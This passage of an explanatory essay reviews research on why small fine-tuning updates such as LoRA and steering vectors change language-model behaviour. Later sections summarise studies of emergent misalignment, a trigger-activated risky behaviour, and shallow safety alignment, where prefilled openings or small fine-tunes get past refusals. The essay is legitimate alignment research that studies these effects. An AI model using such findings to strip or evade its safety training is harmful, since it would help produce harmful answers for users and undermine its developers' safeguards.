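In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab looked for that boundary with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each setup, which was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. In the supervised runs, they trained on one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and measured how well the model predicted the text. High-rank LoRA improved at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner the lower the rank, as one would expect if an adapter has a limited capacity that a large dataset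 uses up.

LoRA's performance depended on batch size (the number of examples used for each gradient step) as well as capacity. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA did worse relative to full fine-tuning as the batch size increased, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the product BA, which is probably harder to train than a full matrix.

#### Why adapting only attention does worse

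Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes every token separately and holds most of the weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, adapting only attention did worse than adapting only the MLP, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP alone. The number of trained parameters does not explain the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256, with about 250 million trained parameters, did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, with about 240 million.

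Schulman's team suggest an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of two examples' gradients. The kernel sums a contribution from every weight, so the layers with the most weights usually dominate it. Malladi and colleagues had found that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning when it adapts all the layers. Adapting attention alone leaves out most of the sum, so learning can differ from full fine-tuning within the first steps, no matter how high the rank is. The explanation is plausible wherever the linear approximation holds.

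#### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

LoRA did best in RL. When Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, rank 1 matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning within noise. They chose Llama because Qwen's mathematical pretraining makes it harder to tell what RL has added. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the larger and harder DeepMath dataset, and every rank they tried followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. They had expected this because a reward provides very little information about each answer.

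This is strong evidence that a low-rank update is enough for this kind of training, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is low-dimensional, because a rank-1 update still has millions of trainable parameters, compared with 13 in TinyLoRA.

### When a higher rank makes training fail

Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that a higher adapter rank can be harmful, even though an adapter of rank 128 can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B by RL on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, with the same recipe at every rank.

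| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

The larger adapters could have expressed the solution that worked at rank 1, so they must have failed because of how training searched the larger space. Most of the change in the failed adapters was concentrated in a small fraction of the directions available to them.

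But high rank is not harmful in itself. Kazakov and Javat also tried QuanTA, which builds the update from several small arrays of numbers and can reach a high rank with few parameters. It scored 84.0%, higher than LoRA did at any rank.

With larger batches, LoRA also failed at rank 64 in both runs that tested it, so there is nothing special about rank 128, though larger batches also meant fewer gradient steps. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no collapse with the same base model and problems from the same collection. That team chose the best learning rate for each rank and kept it constant during training, whereas a constant rate made every method fail in Kazakov and Javat's setup. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to such differences in the training recipe.

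The starting model mattered more than the structure of the update. On the same hard problems, the best LoRA run with Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.7% and the best QuanTA run reached 3.9%.

### Where low rank falls short

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested LoRA on harder tasks than the early classification tests. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and searched for a good learning rate for each. After training on about 100,000 programming questions and answers, LoRA solved 35.8% of the test problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. It matched full fine-tuning's 49.7% only at rank 256, where it solved 49.8%. In mathematics, rank 64 came close, with 62.4% against 64.2%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English differ less from the pretraining text than code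 does.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" reports that LoRA at rank 256 did not match full training in continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code. LoRA scored 22.4% on a set of programming problems, and full training scored 26.3%. Full training had already reached 21.8% after four billion tokens.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more favourable result for LoRA. When models were updated with web pages collected after their original training data, LoRA of sufficient rank matched full training. But only about 30–40% of the page addresses were new, and the updates raised scores on questions about recent news by just four points on average. The two findings are compatible if the rank needed depends on how much new material the model has to learn, as Thinking Machines Lab's learning curves also suggest.

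#### Multi-step procedures

The strongest challenge comes from *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small Qwen models to follow a customer-service procedure over a whole conversation, such as asking what a traveller wanted, offering destinations and confirming a booking only when the details were complete. The models learned from artificial conversations that followed a flowchart, but never saw the flowchart itself. A second language model played the customer in 200 test conversations, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 5.

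| Task success, travel booking | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

The LoRA models reached the end of at least 95% of the conversations, but often by a wrong route, skipping decisions or required information. The gap in task success between LoRA and full fine-tuning was smaller for technical support and larger for an insurance procedure with 55 steps, where the stricter judge gave LoRA at rank 128 a score of 2.10 and full fine-tuning 4.47.

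Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA's rank is too small to hold a procedure, but one of their own measurements makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation. On conversations kept out of training, LoRA at rank 32 predicted the text better than full fine-tuning, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. An adapter that lacked capacity should have predicted worse. They argue that the adapter used its capacity on surface patterns of wording and never learned which step follows from which state.

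The training recipe may also have contributed to the gap. The LoRA models started getting worse at predicting late conversation turns after the third pass through the data. Dennis and colleagues chose the full fine-tuning checkpoint by its loss on held-out conversations, but say only that the LoRA models were trained for 20 passes. If they tested the final LoRA checkpoints, overfitting could explain part of the gap.

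They also used one learning rate at all ranks and set α to twice the rank, so the factor α/r was always 2. BA is a sum of r rank-1 terms whose first changes are equal on average, so with a constant factor the first steps are about eight times larger at rank 128 than at rank 16. This could help explain why the scores fell.

Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the evidence for LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab compared its supervised runs by how well they predicted text, but a model can predict text better and still behave much worse over a long conversation, as happened with the booking models.

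### Full fine-tuning does not produce low-rank updates

The evidence on ordinary updates is more one-sided. The clearest case is in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), where Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI with both methods. LoRA at rank 1 reached 86.8% and full fine-tuning reached 87.5%, but the updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400, out of a possible 768. A rank-1 update was therefore nearly enough for the task, even though unrestricted training produced updates of much higher rank.

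Biderman and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 90% of an update's energy (the sum of its squared entries). When they trained on Python code, the count at the earliest checkpoint was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks, and it increased with further training. But they got a similar spread of energy across directions by adding weak random noise to the original weights. They also point out that finding a high-rank solution does not rule out a low-rank one.

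In the travel-booking model, Dennis and colleagues found a mean effective rank of 888. The strongest 128 directions held 42.5% of the energy on average, but only 27–30% in the MLP matrices. The key and value matrices raise the average because they have at most 256 directions in this model, so rank 128 covers half of them. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-128 matrix could capture more of the energy. Dennis and colleagues infer that even the best possible rank-128 LoRA adapter would miss more than half of the required change.

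This inference assumes that all the energy is useful, which the worked example shows is unsafe. Adding random noise of norm 3 to the rank-1 update of norm 1 leaves the useful direction with only 10% of the energy. For an input along a, that direction still adds a vector of length 1, while the noise adds one of length about 0.05. Removing the noise would therefore discard 90% of the energy but hardly change the output.

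Altaf argued that noise is also the standard for judging whether a rank is high. In a purely random matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the strongest 128 directions would hold about 21% of the energy. In the travel model's query matrices, which are the same size, they held 33%. The update is more concentrated than noise, but much of its spread could still be noise. A direct test would cut the full update down to its strongest 128 directions and have the resulting model take bookings. Dennis and colleagues measured the energy of such an update, but not its effect on behaviour. Their figure refutes the claim that ordinary updates are low-rank, but it leaves open how much rank the procedure needs.

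### What a low-rank update changes in the matrix

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest directions of a matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning barely changed them. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old ones. In the worked example, an intruder dimension would appear if the rank-1 update became stronger than most of the directions in W.

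To find out what these additions do, the researchers weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while the damage training had done to the model's general language ability shrank by a third. In the rank-1 model for MultiNLI, however, reducing the intruders to 10% of their strength lowered accuracy by 18.7%. Much of the models' performance on the task depended on these intruders, but training had often made them stronger than the task required.

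Full fine-tuning can preserve a model's old abilities at least as well as low-rank updates do if the learning rate is low enough. LoRA has a reputation for preserving them better, and Biderman and colleagues found that after training on programming, average scores on general reasoning tests were 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traced this advantage to the choice of learning rate. Biderman's team had used the rate at which each method learned best. When Liu and colleagues included lower rates, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, both in GPT-2 and in Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics. In the GPT-2 runs, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than lower ones.

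In 2021, Hu's team had asked the related question of whether the update uses directions that W already has. They took one query matrix from the middle of GPT-3, with a norm of 61.95, and its rank-4 update, with a norm of 6.91, and measured how strongly W acted along the update's four directions. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the four strongest directions of W. W therefore acted about 16 times as strongly along the update's directions as along random ones, though still very weakly, and the update amplified those directions by a factor of about 21.5.

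This is compatible with the finding of intruder dimensions, because a new direction can be a mixture of many old ones and resemble none of them individually. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA potentially amplifies features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised. If so, a few directions are enough because the model already computes most of what the task requires. Their measurement alone cannot establish this, because it compares matrices and does not test what the amplified directions represent.

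## Explanation three: the pretrained model already holds the behaviour

Pretraining text contains French and English, polite answers and rude ones, worked solutions and bare results. A model that predicts all of it well must be able to continue in any of these ways. If so, fine-tuning needs to add little, because pretraining has already produced the mechanisms for many behaviours and a small update only selects one of them.

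Zhou and colleagues proposed an older form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and collected 1,000. The hypothesis was hard to test because it left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) fills this gap with a formal version.

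*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests a prediction of this idea. If fine-tuning only selects a behaviour, the selection should be the same for every input, since "answer in French" does not depend on the question. Most of an update's effect should then be a constant shift, and the differences between answers should come from the unadapted model.

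### Splitting an update in two

When a weight matrix receives a hidden state z, LoRA's update ΔW adds ΔWz to its output. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term, the shared component, is the same for every input, while the second varies with the input and averages to zero. The average squared length of ΔWz is therefore the sum of the two terms' average squared lengths.

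For example, suppose ΔW has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.3), and two inputs have hidden states (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average hidden state μ is (5, 0).

| Hidden state z | Total effect ΔWz | Shared component ΔWμ | Varying part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (1.1, 1.7) | (1, 2) | (0.1, −0.3) |
| (5, −1) | (0.9, 2.3) | (1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.3) |

The shared component has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5, and the varying part has a squared length of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1, so the shared component accounts for 5/5.1, or 98%, of the total. This ΔW has full rank. The shared component is much larger because the two hidden states are nearly alike. If they were (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average would be zero and the same ΔW would have no shared component.

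In the adapters that Gröger and colleagues trained, the shared component accounted for 89% of the total on average. Such figures are weaker evidence than they look, because real hidden states also have much in common. When the researchers compared hidden states before and after adaptation, the change for each input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average change, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 on the tasks. But an adapter with random, untrained weights reached 0.84, so hidden states tend to shift in similar directions whatever the adapter has learned. Running the model with only one part of the update gives stronger evidence.

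### Running the model on one part of the update

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 models from seven families, with about 0.5 to 27 billion weights. In one experiment, they replaced the adapter's output with the constant ΔWμ at every token of every input. In the other, they subtracted ΔWμ from the adapter's output, leaving only the part that varies. In both, they measured how much of the adapter's gain over the unadapted model remained.

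| Benchmarks | What the model must do | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | Answer questions or classify texts | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | Answer in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | Copy the input, return its last word, or echo it under a condition | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | Apply an arbitrary cipher or an arbitrary lookup table | 74% | 26% |

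Over all nine behaviours (traits, transformations and maps), the shared component alone kept 86% of the gain. It worked even on the transformations, where the right output depends entirely on the input, because the unadapted model can already copy a text and the update only has to make it do so. The shared component is constant, but it can have different effects on different inputs because the later layers combine it with a hidden state that varies with the input.

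The maps kept less of the gain because pretraining doesn't determine their rules. For the lookup table, which assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, the shared component alone kept only 64%.

On the tasks, the shared component alone gave 85% of the gain, but it was not strictly necessary. Adapters without it kept 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. Since 85% and 61% add up to far more than 100%, the shared component and the rest of the update must overlap in what they can do. On the traits and maps, the adapters depended on the shared component much more.

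The figures also depend on which token positions are used for the average. Gröger and colleagues computed μ at the last token of the input, where the model is about to answer. When they averaged over all the prompt tokens instead, the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain on the tasks, and removing it left 93% of the gain. The claim is therefore about the μ computed at the last input token.

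#### The same structure without a rank limit

LoRA's low rank does not cause this pattern. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices on the traits and transformations without a rank limit, the updates had a median stable rank of 47, yet the shared component accounted for 95% of their effect, compared with 90% for LoRA. The worked example shows how a high-rank update can have a simple effect. A matrix may act along many directions, but its inputs mostly activate the same combination of them. The behaviour did rely somewhat less on the shared component without the rank limit. On the traits, that component alone kept 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA.

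For full fine-tuning, the researchers could not separate the two parts, so they compared only directions. The changes for different inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with their average, almost the same as for LoRA. Random adapters had already given 0.84, so this is weak evidence that full fine-tuning also works by a constant push.

### One trained vector per layer

If a constant push is enough, training should be able to learn it directly. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a shift adapter, which keeps all the model's weights frozen and trains one vector per layer. The model adds this vector to the layer's output at every token of every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model.

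Average accuracy across the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.746 with the shift adapter and 0.745 with LoRA. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had 43,008 trained parameters and the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million. The two methods also solved largely the same questions. Of the questions that one method got right only after training, the other typically got 82% right too, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as often.

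The vectors' gains were specific to their own tasks. A shift adapter raised accuracy by 12.4 points on its own task and changed it by −0.4 points on the other 16, the same change a random vector of that length produced on those 16.

Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, but it ran for just 500 steps and used a low-precision number format. Altaf had found that rounding in such a format can erase small weight changes. The lower score therefore does not show that training fewer parameters is better.

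The equal averages also depend on the mix of tasks. On DBpedia, where the model names the topic of an article, the shift adapter raised accuracy from 51% to 99%. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, both it and LoRA raised accuracy from 51% to 54%. Tasks that depend heavily on facts gained little from either method, so the equal averages are weak evidence about whether a constant vector could teach a model facts.

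A shift adapter also has to be fairly exact, so the right vector can be hard to find even when adding a constant vector is enough to produce a behaviour. Over the nine behaviours, the adapter kept at least 90% of its gain when the researchers scaled its vectors to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, or rotated them by up to 34 degrees. It lost half its gain at 50 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees away. Standard methods that compute a vector from differences between hidden states, without training it, scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.68 for the trained vectors.

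### The update acts mainly while the model reads

Gröger and colleagues also tested the trained LoRA adapters on five of the behaviours and on GSM8K maths problems, switching them on for only part of each run. The adapters kept 83% of their gain when active only while the model read the input, and 12% when active only while it wrote the answer. The first token of the answer counts as reading, because the model computes it in the same pass as the input. Later tokens can draw on the hidden states of the input, so a change during reading can still affect the answer after the adapter is off.

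The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B are exceptions to this pattern. In these models, the pirate adapter kept 76% and 81% of its gain, respectively, when active only during writing, and almost none when active only during reading. With the adapter on during writing, they began in their usual style and switched to pirate speech within a sentence.

Examples in the prompt can produce many of the same behaviours without any training, which is called in-context learning. They do not seem to select a behaviour in the same way as LoRA, because the shared component of their effect on the hidden states was almost exactly perpendicular to LoRA's in every layer. On its own, this component kept 46% of the gain on the transformations, while LoRA's kept 89%. The overall changes to the hidden states did become more alike in the later layers, so the two methods seem to reach similar states in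 different ways.

### LoRA as a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a LoRA adapter can work like one. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in invented scenarios that never labelled the options as risky or safe. Afterwards the model could describe itself as risky or cautious, although no training example had asked about this.

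Wang and colleagues found that an adapter in a single layer was enough to produce the behaviour. They recorded the vectors it contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line. For the model that chose safely, the tokens this direction promoted most included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They also trained a steering vector from scratch in place of the adapter, and it worked at least as well.

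A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In another experiment, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The researchers added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model responded correctly to almost all new examples. The vector probably changes the last token's attention query so that it matches something in the rest of the text only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the last token's original attention queries, the trigger stopped working.

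The experiment has limits. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. For tasks about disguised cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, not at every token. Training again from a different random start also gave quite different vectors, so there is no single direction for a behaviour. Gröger and colleagues later found that such different solutions are related, since even the worst point on the straight line between two independently trained shifts for the same behaviour typically kept 99% of the gain.

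A rank-1 update can also change behaviour far beyond the subject of its training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A rank-1 update changes each matrix along only one direction, so it has little room to encode a new set of values. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues found that a direction from one misaligned model could remove misalignment from models trained on other data. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports broad misalignment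 from a vector trained on a single example of malicious code. These results fit the idea that the update selects a general tendency the model already had. But in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, steering vectors from one-layer adapters only partly reproduced the effect. Rao and colleagues also found that the effect was brittle. Their models had seemed to recover after 40 good examples, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the good and bad answers were equally long.

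### Random changes that improve a model

If many behaviours lie close to the pretrained weights, random changes to the weights should sometimes produce one. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and counted how often this improved the score on a task. The share of helpful changes grew with model size. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others, so they describe the pretrained model as surrounded by a thicket of specialists.

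They turned this into a training method by sampling up to 5,000 random changes, keeping the 50 that scored best on examples of the task, and choosing each answer by a vote among the 50 resulting models. This mostly matched or beat RL with the same training compute, although the RL models answered only once, without a vote. The best single model did much worse than the 50 together. On networks without pretraining, the method scored close to zero.

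Part of the improvement was superficial. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% on GSM8K with this method. Of the improvement, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but written in a format the checker rejected, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) then showed that such gains require no change to the weights. They kept OLMo-3-7B-Instruct frozen and made 1,000 variants of it, each with a fixed random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. As before, they selected the variants that did best on sample problems and let them vote. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of variants with noisy weights reached 74.7%, and voting among answers sampled from the ordinary model reached 77.7%.

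Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that specialists surround the pretrained weights, but the improved scores are no longer good evidence that they exist. The broader idea that the model already holds the ability is still fairly well supported. A fixed preference for some tokens cannot solve a maths problem, so the frozen model must already have been able to solve it, and selection and voting only made it do so more reliably.

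Random search is much worse at finding a particular behaviour. Gröger and colleagues tried it on their nine behaviours, with 300 random changes at each noise level. It worked more often for behaviours whose shift adapters tolerated large errors in length and direction, but even in the most tolerant quarter of model-behaviour pairs, it found a successful change in only 17% of cases. In the least tolerant quarter, it found none.

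### When in pretraining a shift begins to work

If a model learns the mechanisms behind a behaviour during pretraining, adding a constant vector should fail to produce that behaviour in an early version of the model and succeed in a later one. The research institute AI2 published versions of its open model OLMo-2-7B from throughout training, which makes this testable. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters and LoRA adapters on 15 of these versions.

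After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on three text classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86. On the other 14 tasks, neither method did better than always giving the most common answer. Four more tasks became learnable by 105 billion tokens, nearly all 17 by 449 billion, and the last by 3,896 billion. From 9 billion tokens on, the two methods' average accuracies stayed within 0.01 of each other.

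They diverged when the researchers trained the model to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. For each script, they trained an adapter on 160 answers written by the finished, instruction-trained model. A script counted as a success if it appeared in most of the 40 test answers.

| Number of scripts out of 42 | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
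| LoRA, shared component only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, shared component removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 | 0 |

After 105 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant push was enough for almost every script. At 9 billion, LoRA also worked for nearly all of them, but only with both parts of its update together. The test checked the script and whether the answer was too short or repetitive, but not whether the Thai was good, so the early model may have learned little more than which characters to use. Even so, a small update can evidently produce a new behaviour quickly without relying on a constant push. The order was the same in Pythia-12B, a model from another laboratory, where LoRA worked on the earliest version tested and the shift adapter worked only after many times more pretraining.

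### Is the explanation circular?

Saying that a behaviour was "already there" explains nothing if the only evidence is that a small update brought it out. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this risk in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained steering vectors by RL and came close to the performance of full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly every model and dataset. They took this as evidence that the models could already solve the problems, but acknowledged their assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features and cannot create new ones.

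A constant vector can store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary pairs and found that they could hold about 200 entries. With a table of 500, the adapters got only 115 entries right, while even a rank-1 LoRA adapter held 95% of the entries. So the success of a constant vector does not by itself prove that the model already held the behaviour.

Gröger and colleagues answer the objection with a stricter criterion. A model counts as holding a capacity only if a constant vector is enough on inputs that were not in the training data. If the vector works only on the training items, it has memorised them. The criterion can rule out a capacity, as it does for the lookup table. Shift adapters trained on 8 of the table's 26 letters answered 28% of prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the others. Adapters trained on 8 examples of a trait, such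 as pirate speech, achieved 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured entirely on new questions.

But the criterion depends on what counts as a new input. In another experiment, a random table assigned one of three answers to each first letter, and the shift adapters learned it from 10,000 lists of made-up words. They then gave almost no wrong answers on lists of new words, whose first letters had all appeared in training. Taken literally, the criterion implies that the models had this capacity all along. They could already recognise a first letter, but pretraining cannot have taught them a table that the researchers made up at random.

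The evidence from the four traits avoids the circularity in a different way. The training answers came from the unadapted model itself, after an instruction such as to talk like a pirate, so the model could already produce the behaviour before this training. The experiment shows that a constant vector can replace the instruction, which helps explain how updates work. It cannot show that fine-tuning in general only brings out existing behaviours, because the researchers chose behaviours that the models already had.

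The most convincing answer to the objection comes from testing models before any adaptation. The researchers invented six rules, each of which assigned one of three answers to a list of made-up words. In four unadapted models, they checked whether a simple linear formula could predict the right answer from the model's hidden states. For three of the rules, based on the first letter or the number of words, the formula was right 77–100% of the time, and shift adapters later reached 70–100%. For the other three, based on the number of letters, the number of vowels or random assignment, the formula and the adapters both stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. No shift adapter learned a rule that the formula had missed. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.98, though this mostly reflects the gap between the two groups of rules.

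This prediction could have failed. LoRA also did better than the shift adapter where the formula found nothing. At rank 64, LoRA reached 55% and 52% on the vowel rule in two models, while the shift adapter reached 37% and 36%. But the researchers fitted the formula to labelled examples, so its success shows that the hidden states contained the information the rule needs, not that the model had learned the rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for a behaviour of more practical concern. Hidden states from before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

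The same circularity appears in the experiment with the 42 scripts. Gröger and colleagues say the shift adapter failed at 9 billion tokens because the capacity had not yet formed. But LoRA produced nearly every script after training on 160 answers, so one could also say that the model already held the scripts and a constant shift could not produce them. The measurements fit both descriptions, which differ only in how they define "held".

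The objection therefore shows that not everything a model learns quickly was there before. It is still compatible with the narrower claim that pretraining has often built the features a new behaviour needs, so an update can get most of its effect by pushing every input in the same direction. Nobody has shown this for the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat, since none of the nine behaviours was a refusal. To settle what a model gets from pretraining, researchers have to change the pretraining itself, for instance by filtering a subject out of the data.

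## Explanation four: safety training changes the first few tokens

A model that begins its answer with a refusal will usually go on refusing, because it has learned to predict text and few texts open with a refusal and then comply. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than how answers begin. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat their 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

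Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment.

A change to only the first few tokens can look thorough. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the conditional probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. The whole answer becomes 500 times less probable. But if that first token appears anyway, the rest of the answer is as probable as it was in the base model.

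### Two measurements from 2024

Qi and colleagues first tested whether a base model needs safety training to refuse. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the opening of a refusal, let them write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
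| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In the same test, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without a supplied opening. Base Gemma with the longest opening did slightly better than aligned Gemma's 2.1%. The judge looked only for harmful content, so a rambling continuation would also have counted as safe. Even so, a five-word opening reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety training did on this test.

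The experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training uses it. To find out, the researchers compared the aligned and base models' predictions along harmful answers. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused, which wrote one for each of the 330 requests. At every position in an answer, the researchers gave both models the request and the answer up to that point, then calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token.

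For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

The curve alone does not prove that safety training is shallow. Text usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so two competent models may agree more at later tokens whatever their training. Llama-2-7B-Chat had also learned to converse, which changes how answers begin even for harmless requests. Making the same measurement on harmless requests would help separate these effects. Prefilling gives more direct evidence, since the aligned models often completed a harmful answer when given its opening.

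### Why one early choice is enough

If the opening decides the answer, a small update only has to move one choice. Group the possible openings into refusals and everything else. The log-odds of refusing are the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. For a model that refuses 10% of the time, they are

ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2

An update that adds 5 to the difference between the two scores raises the log-odds to 2.8. Converting back gives

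1 / (1 + e^(−2.8)) ≈ 0.94

The model now refuses 94% of the time. Adding 5 multiplied the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which turned 1 to 9 into about 16 to 1.

Combining this with the measurement on Llama shows what such a shift could do to whole answers. Suppose that base Llama-2-7B opens with a refusal 10% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration, and that 2.1% of those answers turn out harmful. To reach its overall rate of 68.6%, about 76% of its other answers must be harmful. If refusals become 94% of openings and nothing else changes, the overall rate is

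0.943 × 2.1% + 0.057 × 76% ≈ 6.3%

The harmful-answer rate falls from 69% to 6%, even though the predictions after the opening don't change. The KL divergence is about 2.8 bits at the opening and zero afterwards. This is an idealised version of the curve Qi and colleagues measured.

Subtracting 5 undoes the change just as easily. The model could still produce the harmful continuations after safety training, so fine-tuning does not have to teach them again. In the six-step experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients were accordingly much larger at the first few tokens, where the aligned model predicted the harmful examples worst.

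This would explain why the update affects so many requests, as well as why it can be so small. A hundred examples can teach a model to begin by complying, though not how to answer every harmful request. If much the same process determines how the model begins its answer to every harmful request, changing how it begins some answers will change how it begins the others.

The early choice explains why little has to change in the output. We still need one of the other explanations for why a small change in the weights can shift the score that far.

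### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data and rewards lead safety training to change mainly the first few tokens, even though developers don't intend this. In SFT, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In RL, the model learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with refusals, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for finishing one. Two papers from 2026 formalise these suggestions mathematically.

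#### Reinforcement learning

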